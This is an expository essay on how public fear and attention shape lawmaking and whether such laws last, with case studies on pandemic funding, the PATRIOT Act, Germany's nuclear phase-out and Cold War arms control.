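According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. Concern about climate change fell in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008, which gave the idea some support. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test because it gave billions of people a serious new worry within weeks.

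*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked surveys, news and Twitter in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. The paper concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention but found little evidence for a finite pool of worry. Its co-authors included Elke Weber, the psychologist most closely associated with the original hypothesis.

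British data show the same split. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Respondents' views on the seriousness of climate change barely changed. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. A third of the people in the first survey did not answer the second, and those who did may have had steadier opinions.

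The fall was steeper on American Facebook. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that links about climate change dropped from 0.25% of all links shared to 0.05% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires, most strongly in the western states, where the fires were worst.

Not every study found that worry lasted. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, followed a panel of 7,998 Norwegians and found a small fall in concern about the climate. Another study found a rise in several European countries. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in the second year of the full-scale Russian invasion. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, about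 56% were very or rather worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whom the war had affected least. They suggest that a disaster makes people more alert to other dangers, but anxious people may also give high answers to both questions, which a single survey cannot rule out.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who had worried about the climate in 2019 still said they were worried when asked, but they had stopped bringing it up themselves. This is a problem for campaigners, because a minister who listens for what voters bring up would have concluded that the issue could wait.

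### If the vote comes eighteen months later

The longer a law takes to reach a vote, the less public attention may remain behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that attention halves every three months after its peak. A law that reaches a vote eighteen months after the peak would have 1/64 of that attention behind it, or less than 2%. A law that reaches a vote in six weeks would have about 71%.

No one has shown that attention fades at this rate, or at any constant rate. The Facebook figures suggest that attention may fall in a few weeks when a bigger story arrives, and it might last much longer without one.

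The calculation also leaves out new shocks. If a second accident in month twelve returned attention to its peak, a quarter would remain at the vote instead of a sixty-fourth. If attention settles at a tenth of its peak rather than falling to zero, as Downs's last stage would allow, about 11% is left after eighteen months.

Organised groups are probably the most important omission. A trade association or campaign has paid staff who follow a bill through committee even when nobody is tweeting about it, and movements such as the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s can keep a subject in the news. But the companies that would have to pay for a new rule also have staff and stay interested, so when public attention fades, they and the campaigners may be left with very unequal resources.

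### Having a plan ready

The other way to deal with fading attention is to do the slow work before the alarm starts. The political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens in a 1984 book about the American government. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, he pictured three more or less independent streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, policy ideas that specialists develop, and political conditions such as a change of government. Occasionally a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and someone can join the three. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who put time and money into doing this.

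Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that specialists may have to produce solutions before policymakers notice the problem, because attention often shifts before anyone can work out the options from scratch. People usually imagine policy-making in the opposite order. Cairney and Zahariadis add that most windows of opportunity for policy change close before anyone can use them.

Kingdon's account is popular partly because it is loose. DeLeo and his co-authors acknowledge complaints that researchers who apply it lack rigour and do not share definitions of its main concepts. It is also much easier to identify an open window after a law has passed than in advance. Still, it is hard to dispute that preparing early helps. In the illustration above, supporters with a finished draft would have most of the public's attention, while those who began drafting after the disaster would have almost none.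 So the people who raise public alarm and the people who quietly prepare may need each other, even when they don't get on.

However, a finished draft is not necessarily a good one. In an emergency, officials take whatever draft is available, which may have been written for another purpose.

### Why some reforms last

Whether a law lasts depends less on public feeling than on who comes to rely on it. In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines, emissions trading, welfare and government purchasing. The reforms that lasted broke up the old arrangements and gave new groups a reason to defend what replaced them.

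Airline deregulation is the clearest case of a reform that lasted. Until 1978 a federal board decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) recounts Patashnik's explanation of why deregulation survived. Congress abolished the board, so no agency was left to bring the old rules back. Several old carriers that might have lobbied for those rules went bankrupt, while new airlines started up and the survivors invested in new routes. By contrast, the 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but didn't stop Congress and lobbyists from opening new ones.

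In the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, Patashnik says that policies generally last when their supporters have a stake in them, when companies or consumers have made investments they cannot easily undo, and when opponents are weak or divided. He gives little weight to opinion polls from the time a law passes. This suggests that the fear that helps pass a law may not protect it afterward.

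He also cites a study of American federal programmes. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4% to 5% chance that the government will change or end it. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would be changed or ended within a decade. The risk is much lower after that, and about 15% of programmes end within twenty years. Every law on AI safety is less than ten years old and so still in the period of higher risk.

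Other evidence suggests that laws are more durable than that. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a post about research on American referendums, puts the half-life of a policy at about fifty years. At that rate, 98% of a law's initial effect would remain after eighteen months, the time it took attention to fall below 2% in the illustration. The two findings are compatible because a programme needs money every year and a rule on the statute book generally doesn't. But officials can stop enforcing a rule that is still law.

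Laws against long-horizon risks are particularly hard to sustain because people pay for protection now and benefit later, if ever. In 1988 Congress added protection against catastrophic medical bills to Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older Americans. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government, the elderly protested at paying premiums immediately for future benefits. Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

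### Pandemic money, 2001 to 2026

Patashnik says it is much harder to build a broad coalition around public health rules that slightly reduce the spread of disease, even if they do a great deal of good. People who avoid an infection don't know that they would have caught it. Spending on preparedness has risen and fallen largely as this would suggest.

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, the US Congress raised federal preparedness grants to state and local health departments from well under $100 million to over $900 million a year. SARS, a new coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide, appeared while the grants were near their peak, and fear of bird flu led Congress to provide about $6 billion more in 2005 and 2006. By 2019 the state grants had fallen to $675 million, about half their 2002 value after inflation, and a similar programme for hospitals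 had fallen from $515 million in 2004 to about $265 million. Research money became scarce too. By 2016 scientists in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials but could not find anyone to pay for the trials.

The pattern repeated faster with Ebola. In December 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion to fight the epidemic in West Africa, including roughly $600 million to help poorer countries detect outbreaks over the next five years. Sixteen months later, Congress was slow to fund a response to the Zika virus, so the Obama administration redirected about $500 million of unspent Ebola money to it. In early 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was planning to cut its outbreak-prevention work from 49 countries to 10. Congress found enough money to avoid the deepest cuts, but that spring the White House closed the global health security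 office it had set up after Ebola.

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress spent about $4.6 trillion on relief. In 2022, President Joe Biden asked for $88 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic, less than 2% of the relief spending, but Congress did not provide it. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated the international gap in preparedness funding at $10.5 billion a year, but by 2023 a new Pandemic Fund had drawn about $2 billion in pledges to cover several years.

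Cuts followed under Donald Trump. In 2025 his administration moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era health grants and ended 22 vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Its 2026 budget proposal would have ended the state and hospital grants, but Congress kept them. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization.

Some of this decline was reasonable, since nobody needs to keep paying for emergency wards after an epidemic. As Downs would predict, spending did not fall all the way back. In 2019 the state grants were still several times their 2001 level. Rules and institutions lasted better than funding. In 2005, partly because of SARS, governments agreed on international rules for reporting outbreaks, which are still in force. Taiwan kept the command centre it opened after SARS and used it in January 2020. After Ebola, governments and charities founded a coalition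 to develop vaccines, and it was funding work on a COVID-19 vaccine within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Senate had passed it by 98 votes to 1. Congress could act this quickly partly because officials already knew what they wanted. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration had asked for broader wiretapping powers, and Congress had rejected many of them. The 2001 attacks opened a policy window, Kingdon's term for a chance to pass such proposals.

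Congress was nervous enough about the surveillance provisions to make 16 of them expire at the end of 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent and kept renewing the other two, along with a related power from 2004, until March 2020, when all three lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree. Most of the rest of the act remains law, including searches that police disclose only later and rules that require banks to check their customers. Banks built whole departments to comply with those rules, and Patashnik thinks this kind of investment makes a law hard to undo.

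The fact that these powers lasted does not show that they worked. The government had used one of them to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Police made 11,129 requests connected with delayed-notice searches in 2013, of which only 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs.

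Defenders of the act have a better case on other provisions. The act helped intelligence officers and criminal investigators share what they knew, and the official inquiry into the attacks found that poor sharing had helped the hijackers. Any attacks the act prevented are also hard to count. But this argument applies to the act as a whole, and it doesn't explain why the bulk collection of phone records should have lasted until 2015. Congress ended that programme only after Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed it to the press in 2013 and set off a second wave of alarm, this time about the government.

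### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany's parliament passed a law in April 2002 to close the country's nuclear reactors by the early 2020s, according to BMK, Austria's climate ministry. The phase-out is often attributed to panic over Fukushima, the Japanese reactor accident of March 2011, but the law came nearly nine years earlier. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself after Fukushima, shut eight reactors almost at once and set the end of 2022 as the final date. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

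*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly data from German power plants to estimate what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. It found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of about $12 billion a year. Over 70% of that cost came from deaths due to air pollution, about 1,100 a year according to the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. People still quote these figures, but the journal version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with air pollution still the largest part.

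*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates that the exit had caused 950 million tonnes of extra carbon dioxide and 24,000 early deaths by March 2026. Over fifteen years, that averages about 1,600 deaths a year, nearly 50% more than the economists' first estimate.

Defenders of the nuclear exit answer that coal did not replace nuclear power. Fraunhofer ISE (2024), a German solar energy research institute, found that in the year after the last closures, renewables replaced the nuclear output and fossil generation fell. Innovation4E's *One year after the nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2024) adds that fossil generation in 2023 was the lowest since 1965. But Germany went from net exports of 21.3 terawatt-hours of electricity to net imports of 22.9. That 44 terawatt-hour swing was more than a quarter of what its fossil plants and waste incinerators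 produced that year. Coal use might also have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running.

*Nuclear phase-out*, which compares Germany with a weighted mix of similar countries, comes closer to answering that question and partly supports each side. After the exit began, Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the comparison group's, mainly because of coal, but the gap narrowed and had disappeared by 2023. On this evidence, the exit did most of its damage in the earlier years, though closing the gap did not reverse the extra emissions and deaths from that period.

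The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power* (2026) argues that Germany would be much worse off without the exit because renewables are now by far the cheapest source of electricity and nuclear the most expensive. That is a good argument against building new reactors, but Germany was closing existing ones, which cost far less to run. A stronger argument would be that the exit pushed Germany to build wind and solar power sooner. emLab's *Out of phase*, in which economists describe their own study, says that they allowed for faster investment in renewables and still found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power through 2019.

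The exit may also have prevented a serious accident. Jarvis and his co-authors say the exit would look worthwhile only to policymakers who considerably overestimated the risk or cost of an accident. As a rough calculation, if a serious accident cost €200 billion, about what Japan expected to pay for Fukushima, an exit that costs €3 billion to €8 billion a year would break even only if it prevented one every 25 to 67 years, which is an implausibly high rate for a few German reactors. If the accident cost ten times as much, because it forced the evacuation of a large city, preventing one every 250 to 670 years would be enough, and the case against the exit would be less clear. The result depends heavily on how bad the worst accident could be, and nobody has good data on that.

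The exit lasted for the reasons Patashnik gives. Operators dismantled reactors, let staff go and stopped ordering fuel, and the state agreed to pay them €2.4 billion in compensation. By the time gas prices soared in 2022, few people in the industry wanted to start again.

### Lasting and being right

A law made in fear can fade, as much of the pandemic money did. If it lasts, it can do harm, as the German exit did for at least its first decade if the economists are right, or it can be sound. The same scare may produce both kinds of lasting law. After September 11 the American government required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors and put thousands more armed air marshals on flights, and both measures are still in place. The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 per life saved and the marshals about $180 million.

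Patashnik's conditions protect wasteful measures such as the marshals just as well as useful ones such as the doors. Either kind is hard to repeal once it has an agency, a group of people who depend on it and an investment that nobody wants to write off. Campaigners who entrench their law in this way also make it harder to fix any mistakes in it.

An expiry date is the usual compromise, since it forces legislators to reconsider the law when they are calmer. It worked fairly well for the phone records, because the approaching 2015 deadline made Congress choose between reforming the power and losing it. But it suits powers that somebody, such as the police or an intelligence agency, wants to keep and will argue to renew. The five-year Ebola money also had an expiry date, and few voters noticed when it was running out.

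## Did fear of nuclear war bring arms control?

During the Cold War, millions of people marched against nuclear weapons, while a much smaller number of scientists from both sides met privately to discuss how to limit them. Supporters of each method have claimed credit for the treaties governments signed in those years. In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons anywhere except underground. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two superpowers gave up an entire class of missiles.

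### Strontium-90 and the baby teeth

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific released more than twice the expected energy. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, learning how far fallout could spread led many people to see testing as a direct threat to their health, and by the mid-1950s public opposition had become a significant political force in America and abroad.

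Parents worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that behaves like calcium in the body. Rain washed it onto grass, cows ate the grass, and the strontium built up in the bones and teeth of children who drank the milk. In St. Louis, a group called the Committee for Nuclear Information asked families for baby teeth so it could measure the strontium in them. Schools, churches, libraries, scout groups and dentists helped collect 320,000 teeth (Alvarez and Mangano, 2022).

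The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland* reports that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. The Missouri Encyclopedia gives a thirty-fold rise since 1951. The starting level was close to zero, so these multiples don't show how likely a child was to fall ill, terrifying as they sound. They did show that fallout from the bombs was getting into ordinary families' food. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University in St. Louis, presented the results to the Senate when it was considering the test ban treaty.

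The tooth survey had nearly everything that later experiments found helpful in a fear appeal. The harm was serious, it threatened the listener's own family, and there was an obvious remedy, although only governments could apply it. President John F. Kennedy made the same appeal when he announced the treaty in July 1963, speaking of "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones", according to the History News Network.

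The historian Lawrence Wittner, whose work a Wilson Center event discussed, credits public pressure with both the testing moratorium of 1958 and Kennedy's signing of the test ban treaty in 1963. Kennedy's speech is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it shows which argument he thought would win over the country, and he had other reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the superpowers close to war only nine months before, and the leaders with the power to act were themselves afraid. In Slate's *What Good Is Fear?*, the historian of science Spencer Weart says that Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both remarked privately during the crisis that it could end humanity.

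### Why the tests went underground

Many campaigners and officials had wanted to ban every test, but underground tests were hard to detect. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect far away, while an underground explosion looks much like a small earthquake on a seismometer. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviet Union could make the signal 300 times weaker by setting off bombs in huge, deep caverns. The physicists von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*, call this claim exaggerated. The United States demanded the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government suspected that inspections would be a cover for spying.

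Scientists tried to close the gap through Pugwash, private conferences that began in 1957 and brought together researchers from both blocs. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) stress its "distinctive" way of working and its role as a political actor across borders. Participants came as individuals, though many also advised their governments. In 1962 some proposed placing sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", on Soviet territory to reduce the need for visiting inspectors. Khrushchev offered to allow three, along with two or three inspections a year. The Americans would not go below seven inspections, and the negotiators settled for banning all but underground tests.

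It is hard to divide the credit between the public and the scientists because both explanations predict the same treaty. Tests in the air were the ones that put strontium into milk, so public fear made a ban on them attractive. They were also the ones that governments could detect without entering each other's territory, which made the ban possible.

The treaty reduced fallout. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in four years, and the St. Louis researchers stopped collecting teeth. The three countries that had signed stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France and China, which had not signed, continued for years. Alvarez and Mangano call the treaty the first global environmental agreement.

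The treaty did much less to reduce the risk of nuclear war. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is Nuclear Testing?*, testing moved underground and did not slow down. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, goes further, saying the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. New Books Network's *Political Fallout*, which discusses a history by Toshihiro Higuchi, describes the arms race accelerating afterwards.

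The protests faded as well. The historian Paul Boyer told Studio C Chicago that millions of Americans came to feel "this issue is under control", and that Vietnam and Watergate then drew the public's attention away. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning and went home. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer quotes the diplomat George Kennan, who said in 1981, "We have gone on piling weapon upon weapon, missile upon missile".

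Governments could deal with fallout without ending the arms race, and a government under pressure will usually look for the least demanding measure that relieves the pressure. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests, was a reasonable agreement because it removed a real hazard and the dispute over inspections had blocked a full ban. But it also deprived campaigners of the argument that had made nuclear weapons a household concern. People who had marched mainly about fallout in their children's milk had little reason to march against underground tests in Nevada.

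### The freeze

Mass protest returned around 1980. Tension between the superpowers was rising, and some members of Ronald Reagan's new administration talked about surviving a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a defence official, said people could dig a hole, cover it with doors and throw dirt on top, and that with enough shovels everyone would make it.

Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, turned alarm about nuclear war into a simple demand that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner explains in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg chose a mutual freeze because most Americans would reject a one-sided one. Organisers put the campaign's headquarters in St. Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast, to keep it respectable.

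On 12 June 1982, close to a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn, ten states voted on a nuclear freeze, and nine approved it. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% favoured a freeze and 20% opposed it. That spring, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution that would not have bound the president, but the Republican-controlled Senate defeated a similar one.

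Public support for a nuclear freeze was broad but not deep. The psychologist Susan Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments, some dating back to 1945. Typical Americans expected to die if a nuclear war came, and respondents to a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of one in their lifetime at about a third. Yet typical Americans seldom thought about nuclear war, and most did nothing beyond telling a pollster that they favoured a freeze.

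Activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and believing citizens could prevent it. Their opinions were only somewhat stronger than everyone else's. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, also thought war likely, but believed they could survive it and could not prevent it. This fits Witte's model, in which efficacy decides what people do about a threat. It doesn't show whether the belief or the activism came first, though, since joining a movement may itself persuade people that movements work.

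Campaigners for a nuclear freeze won the Democratic Party's endorsement in 1984, but Reagan won the election easily. Press coverage had dropped sharply after 1983, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group. No government ever negotiated the freeze itself.

### A hundred million viewers

Few frightening messages have reached as many people at once as *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri that the ABC television network broadcast on 20 November 1983. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, more than half of American adults.

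Both sides expected the broadcast to change minds. Freeze groups organised viewing parties. The publisher of the conservative *National Review* predicted "an ignorant public hysteria", and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for distraught viewers. But the hotlines received few calls. One operator in Washington said, "We anticipated a panic," but thought people had reacted thoughtfully instead.

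For *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), interviewers telephoned random samples of Americans nationwide on the evening ABC broadcast *The Day After*, both before and after the film. The researchers also examined calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. They found that the film did not change views on armaments or start a new movement. The one surprise was that the public rallied behind President Reagan.

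Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film aired and the same people again afterwards. They found much more change, because they asked about more than policy. After the film aired, respondents had nuclear war on their minds more, thought survival less likely, wanted less to survive, and felt less able to help prevent a war. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

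Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched the film. The publicity had reached them too, which made them a poor comparison group. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would therefore have underestimated the effect of the whole event, and a before-and-after survey can't separate the film's effect from that of other news in those weeks.

Fiske's review covers dozens of studies of the film, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country. She cites 14 papers that found no effect on nuclear policy preferences. The extra attention faded within several weeks. People did contact antinuclear groups, but mostly for information. She also reports no effect on people's sense of political efficacy, which conflicts with Schofield and Pavelchak's later article. A 1970 study of a documentary about Hiroshima and Nagasaki had similarly found more anxiety but no change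 in policy views.

One reason for the null result is that so many Americans already supported a freeze that few were left to convert. The film also didn't address how to prevent nuclear war, as David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained. As soon as it ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC to give the administration's answer, that nuclear weapons existed so that nobody would use them. Viewers who wanted reassurance got it from the government that the freeze campaign opposed, which may help explain the rally behind Reagan.

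Overpeck finds that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy, though people often say it changed him. Reagan saw it before the public did, and Mental Floss quotes his diary: "It's very effective and left me greatly depressed." In the same entry, he concluded that the country must do all it can "to have a deterrent". Fiske argues that when an issue comes to mind, people tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, and Reagan's diary entry seems to be an example.

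### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before the broadcast, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues had warned that smoke from burning cities could rise above the clouds, where rain would not wash it out, and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Even the side that struck first might starve. Powell says in a thesis on the episode that the team went to newspapers and Congress and put publicity ahead of normal scientific review.

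This made it easier for opponents to dismiss the work when some later models predicted a milder cooling. The basic idea has lasted better than its early critics expected. Australian wildfires have shown that smoke can reach the stratosphere and dim the sun, but nobody has measured how much soot a burning modern city would send up, and the size of the cooling depends on it. Jacobin's *Thermonuclear Slop and the Return of the Bomb*, a March 2026 essay on a book by the science writer Mark Lynas, cites the fires and goes too far in saying that research has moved nuclear winter from plausible to confirmed.

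The effect of nuclear winter models on policy is uncertain. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, said long afterwards that the models had been a great stimulus to act. But the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence.

### Who gets the credit for the INF Treaty?

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. NATO responded with a plan to deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles from late 1983, and huge demonstrations broke out in the countries due to receive them. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", which would leave neither side with any such missiles. The Soviet government refused, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived. Four years later the two governments signed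 a treaty very close to what Reagan had proposed. *Milestones*, the State Department's history, notes that no earlier treaty had required the two countries to destroy existing weapons.

Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* argues, largely from interviews and memoirs, that public pressure helped bring arms control. Reagan wrote that the zero option "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, joked to a European campaigner that the government had got the idea from the protesters' banners. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, described the freeze as a threat to the president's re-election and to funding for new weapons, and he ran a group of officials from several agencies to fight it. Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration wanted.

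Some officials expected Moscow to refuse the offer. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency, recalled that West European governments were "scared to death" of their publics, and a generous-sounding offer would calm them while the missiles were deployed. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted she had gone along "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". When Gorbachev did accept, Shultz judged that withdrawing the offer would be "political dynamite". The protests had shrunk by then, but the offer they had helped to bring about still stood.

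This is good evidence that protest shaped what Washington offered, but weaker evidence that it produced the treaty. McFarlane spoke to Wittner in 1999, after the outcome was known, and a campaign to defeat the freeze is hardly a concession to it. Peterson, a critic, says Wittner gives the movement credit without acknowledging that it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes a narrower claim in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), that protest can push an American government into arms talks. That claim holds up better against the criticism, because a movement can help start talks even if it has lost its influence by the time they end.

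In his 1999 history *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista looks at the Soviet side and argues that networks of scientists and physicians, including Pugwash, carried ideas about arms control into a closed system. In a favourable review of the book, also titled *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) says that Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing came at least partly from these outsiders and did not reflect creative thinking in the defence or foreign ministries.

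The best-documented case is Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Von Hippel and colleagues, who worked with Velikhov, describe how his access to Gorbachev made joint test monitoring possible. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that Soviet and American scientists jointly monitor each other's test sites. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend, and by July American seismologists were setting up instruments in Kazakhstan, near the main Soviet test site. Negotiators in 1963 had failed to agree on this kind of access.

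In August 1986 the House voted to stop all but the smallest American nuclear tests as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not pass a halt until 1992. This was a success for the freeze campaign's cause, since the campaign had asked for an end to testing, but the scientists had helped to remove the old objection that nobody could check compliance.

In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space. At first Gorbachev would not agree to other arms cuts, including those that became the INF Treaty, unless Reagan limited it. Roald Sagdeev, a Soviet space scientist and one of the three authors, led studies which concluded that cheap countermeasures could defeat such a system. If so, the Soviet Union could safely drop its condition, as Gorbachev did in February 1987. Sagdeev and his co-authors are describing their own achievements,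 and they say that many others helped. But a single adviser whom the leader trusted could influence Soviet policy more than mass protests could.

The records of the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee, are more valuable evidence than memoirs because they were made at the time of the decision. In discussions published by the National Security Archive, Yegor Ligachev, one of its more conservative members, favoured cutting medium-range missiles at once because Soviet defence would be no weaker and "we would win a lot in public opinion". Wittner cites notes from the same month that record Gorbachev calling the move a response to world opinion. Western opinion therefore did matter in Moscow, though partly because Soviet leaders wanted to win it over.

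Other evidence points to Gorbachev. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) shows that the Soviet side made most of the boldest proposals of 1987, for deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* notes that Gorbachev gave up some of his military's most advanced systems, including the Oka, a short-range missile. Three Soviet leaders before him had faced the same Western protests without making such a deal.

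George H. W. Bush gave the rival account in 1992: "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner replies that Gorbachev and his aides denied that American power had intimidated them. But Gorbachev conceded to The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying the SS-20 missiles had been a mistake because it let the United States put Pershings within five minutes of Moscow, which was "like holding a gun to our head". He feared that an accident or a technical fault could start a war.

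This is awkward for the protesters, because if they had kept the Pershings out in 1983, Gorbachev would have had one less reason to give up his own missiles. He might have given them up anyway, as he made other cuts without getting anything in return. It is also awkward for people who think strength worked by some means other than fear, because the Pershings influenced Gorbachev by frightening him. However, they had been frightening Soviet leaders since 1983 without producing an agreement.

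The most plausible explanation combines several causes. Protest helped get the zero option proposed and made it hard to withdraw. The Pershings gave Moscow a reason to want it, scientists helped show that the space shield need not block a deal, and Gorbachev accepted terms his predecessors had refused. Of these, Gorbachev seems the hardest to replace. Public fear peaked in 1982 and 1983, when the talks were making no progress.

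### What else the fear did

Weart, who wrote *Nuclear Fear*, a history of how people have imagined the atom, argues in the Slate interview that fear sometimes restrained leaders. He also says that it may have "intensified suspicion and hostility on both sides", and that it helped American presidents gather powers far beyond what the constitution's framers had imagined. A president who may have only minutes to answer an attack cannot wait for Congress.

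Fear of nuclear war also produced fatalism. The share of Americans who rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in the early 1980s. That change was probably sensible as arsenals grew, but it gave people little to do. Fiske describes "altruistic fatalists", who thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and decided to do good in the meantime. They reported little anxiety, so pollsters who measured only worry would have counted them as complacent.

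Weart's books also trace how images of the bomb spread to nuclear power, so that people saw a reactor as a bomb that could go off. After tests disappeared from view in 1963, reactors were the most visible nuclear objects left. The influence also ran the other way, as the ABC executive behind *The Day After* got the idea from *The China Syndrome*, a film about an accident at a nuclear power station. The Jacobin essay blames the association on English using "nuclear" for both weapons and power, and says German uses different words. But Germans also protested against reactors, under the slogan "Atomkraft? Nein danke", and Germany closed its plants. Some fear of reactors was also reasonable, since accidents do happen.

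### Nuclear fear in 2026

*Nuclear fear and anxiety* (Wertsch, 2025) describes how fear of nuclear war has risen and fallen since 1945, with peaks in 1962 and the 1980s. It rose again in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and President Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on alert. Searches for "nuclear war" jumped, and traffic to NUKEMAP, a website that shows what a bomb would do to a chosen city, rose to 20 times its normal level and crashed the site. Searches and traffic then fell. Searches measure attention, so the drop doesn't show that people stopped being afraid. But nothing like the rally of June 1982 followed.

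Arms control has meanwhile broken down. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. A month later, according to Jacobin, President Emmanuel Macron announced plans to expand France's arsenal. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that the world's stock of warheads has grown by a few hundred in three years, mostly because of China, although it remains far below its 1980s peak.

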